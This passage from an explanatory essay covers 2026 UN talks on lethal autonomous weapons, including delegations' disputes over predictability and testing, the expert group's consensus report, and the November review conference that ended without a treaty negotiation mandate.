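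Delegations argued over those words in the group's last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows the chair proposing to drop the word "adequate", which some found ambiguous. The chair also proposed requiring that a weapon's effects be predictable, as well as its operation. Russia objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. The United States was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but opposed a separate ban, arguing that existing prohibitions already covered the matter.

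Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the terms. A person can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon behaves predictably, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon does so consistently. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible. Russia still had a point about definitions, because "predictable" could mean a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in familiar traffic or a limit on the worst case in any traffic, and a weapon could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

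The wording on tests also caused trouble because it made no allowance for trials on closed ranges, which are neither simulations nor battlefield use. The chair explained that the group had moved towards limiting tests to simulations so that no state would treat a battlefield as a testing ground. That aim is sensible, but the faults in the US Navy's boat trials appeared when real boats met on the water, and a rule that recognised only simulations would give states no reason to hold such trials.

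The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates the last revised draft to the day before. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but finds problems in its description of these weapons. Earlier drafts referred to components functionally integrated with a weapon. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together", if they can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention.

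Sari is concerned that a sensor in a network may feed one weapon today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system. States might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. The wider scope has some merit for a reviewer, because a component that is harmless by itself can cause a wrongful engagement, as with the coastal battery's slow identification receiver.

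The report creates little legal pressure to test. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey stated shortly before the report's adoption that the elements created no new obligations and that each state would conduct legal reviews under its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

Even so, many states wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, counted 76 states ready to negotiate on that basis. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

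The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November and ended on Saturday the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up on a protocol, the CCW's form of binding agreement, and accepted an "instrument" whose legal force states would decide later. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

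The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and will then recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold describes the planned instrument as having "no clear content", and the conference did not settle how predictable a weapon must be or how a state should show this. For now, each government decides both questions for itself, under Article 36 or its own policy.
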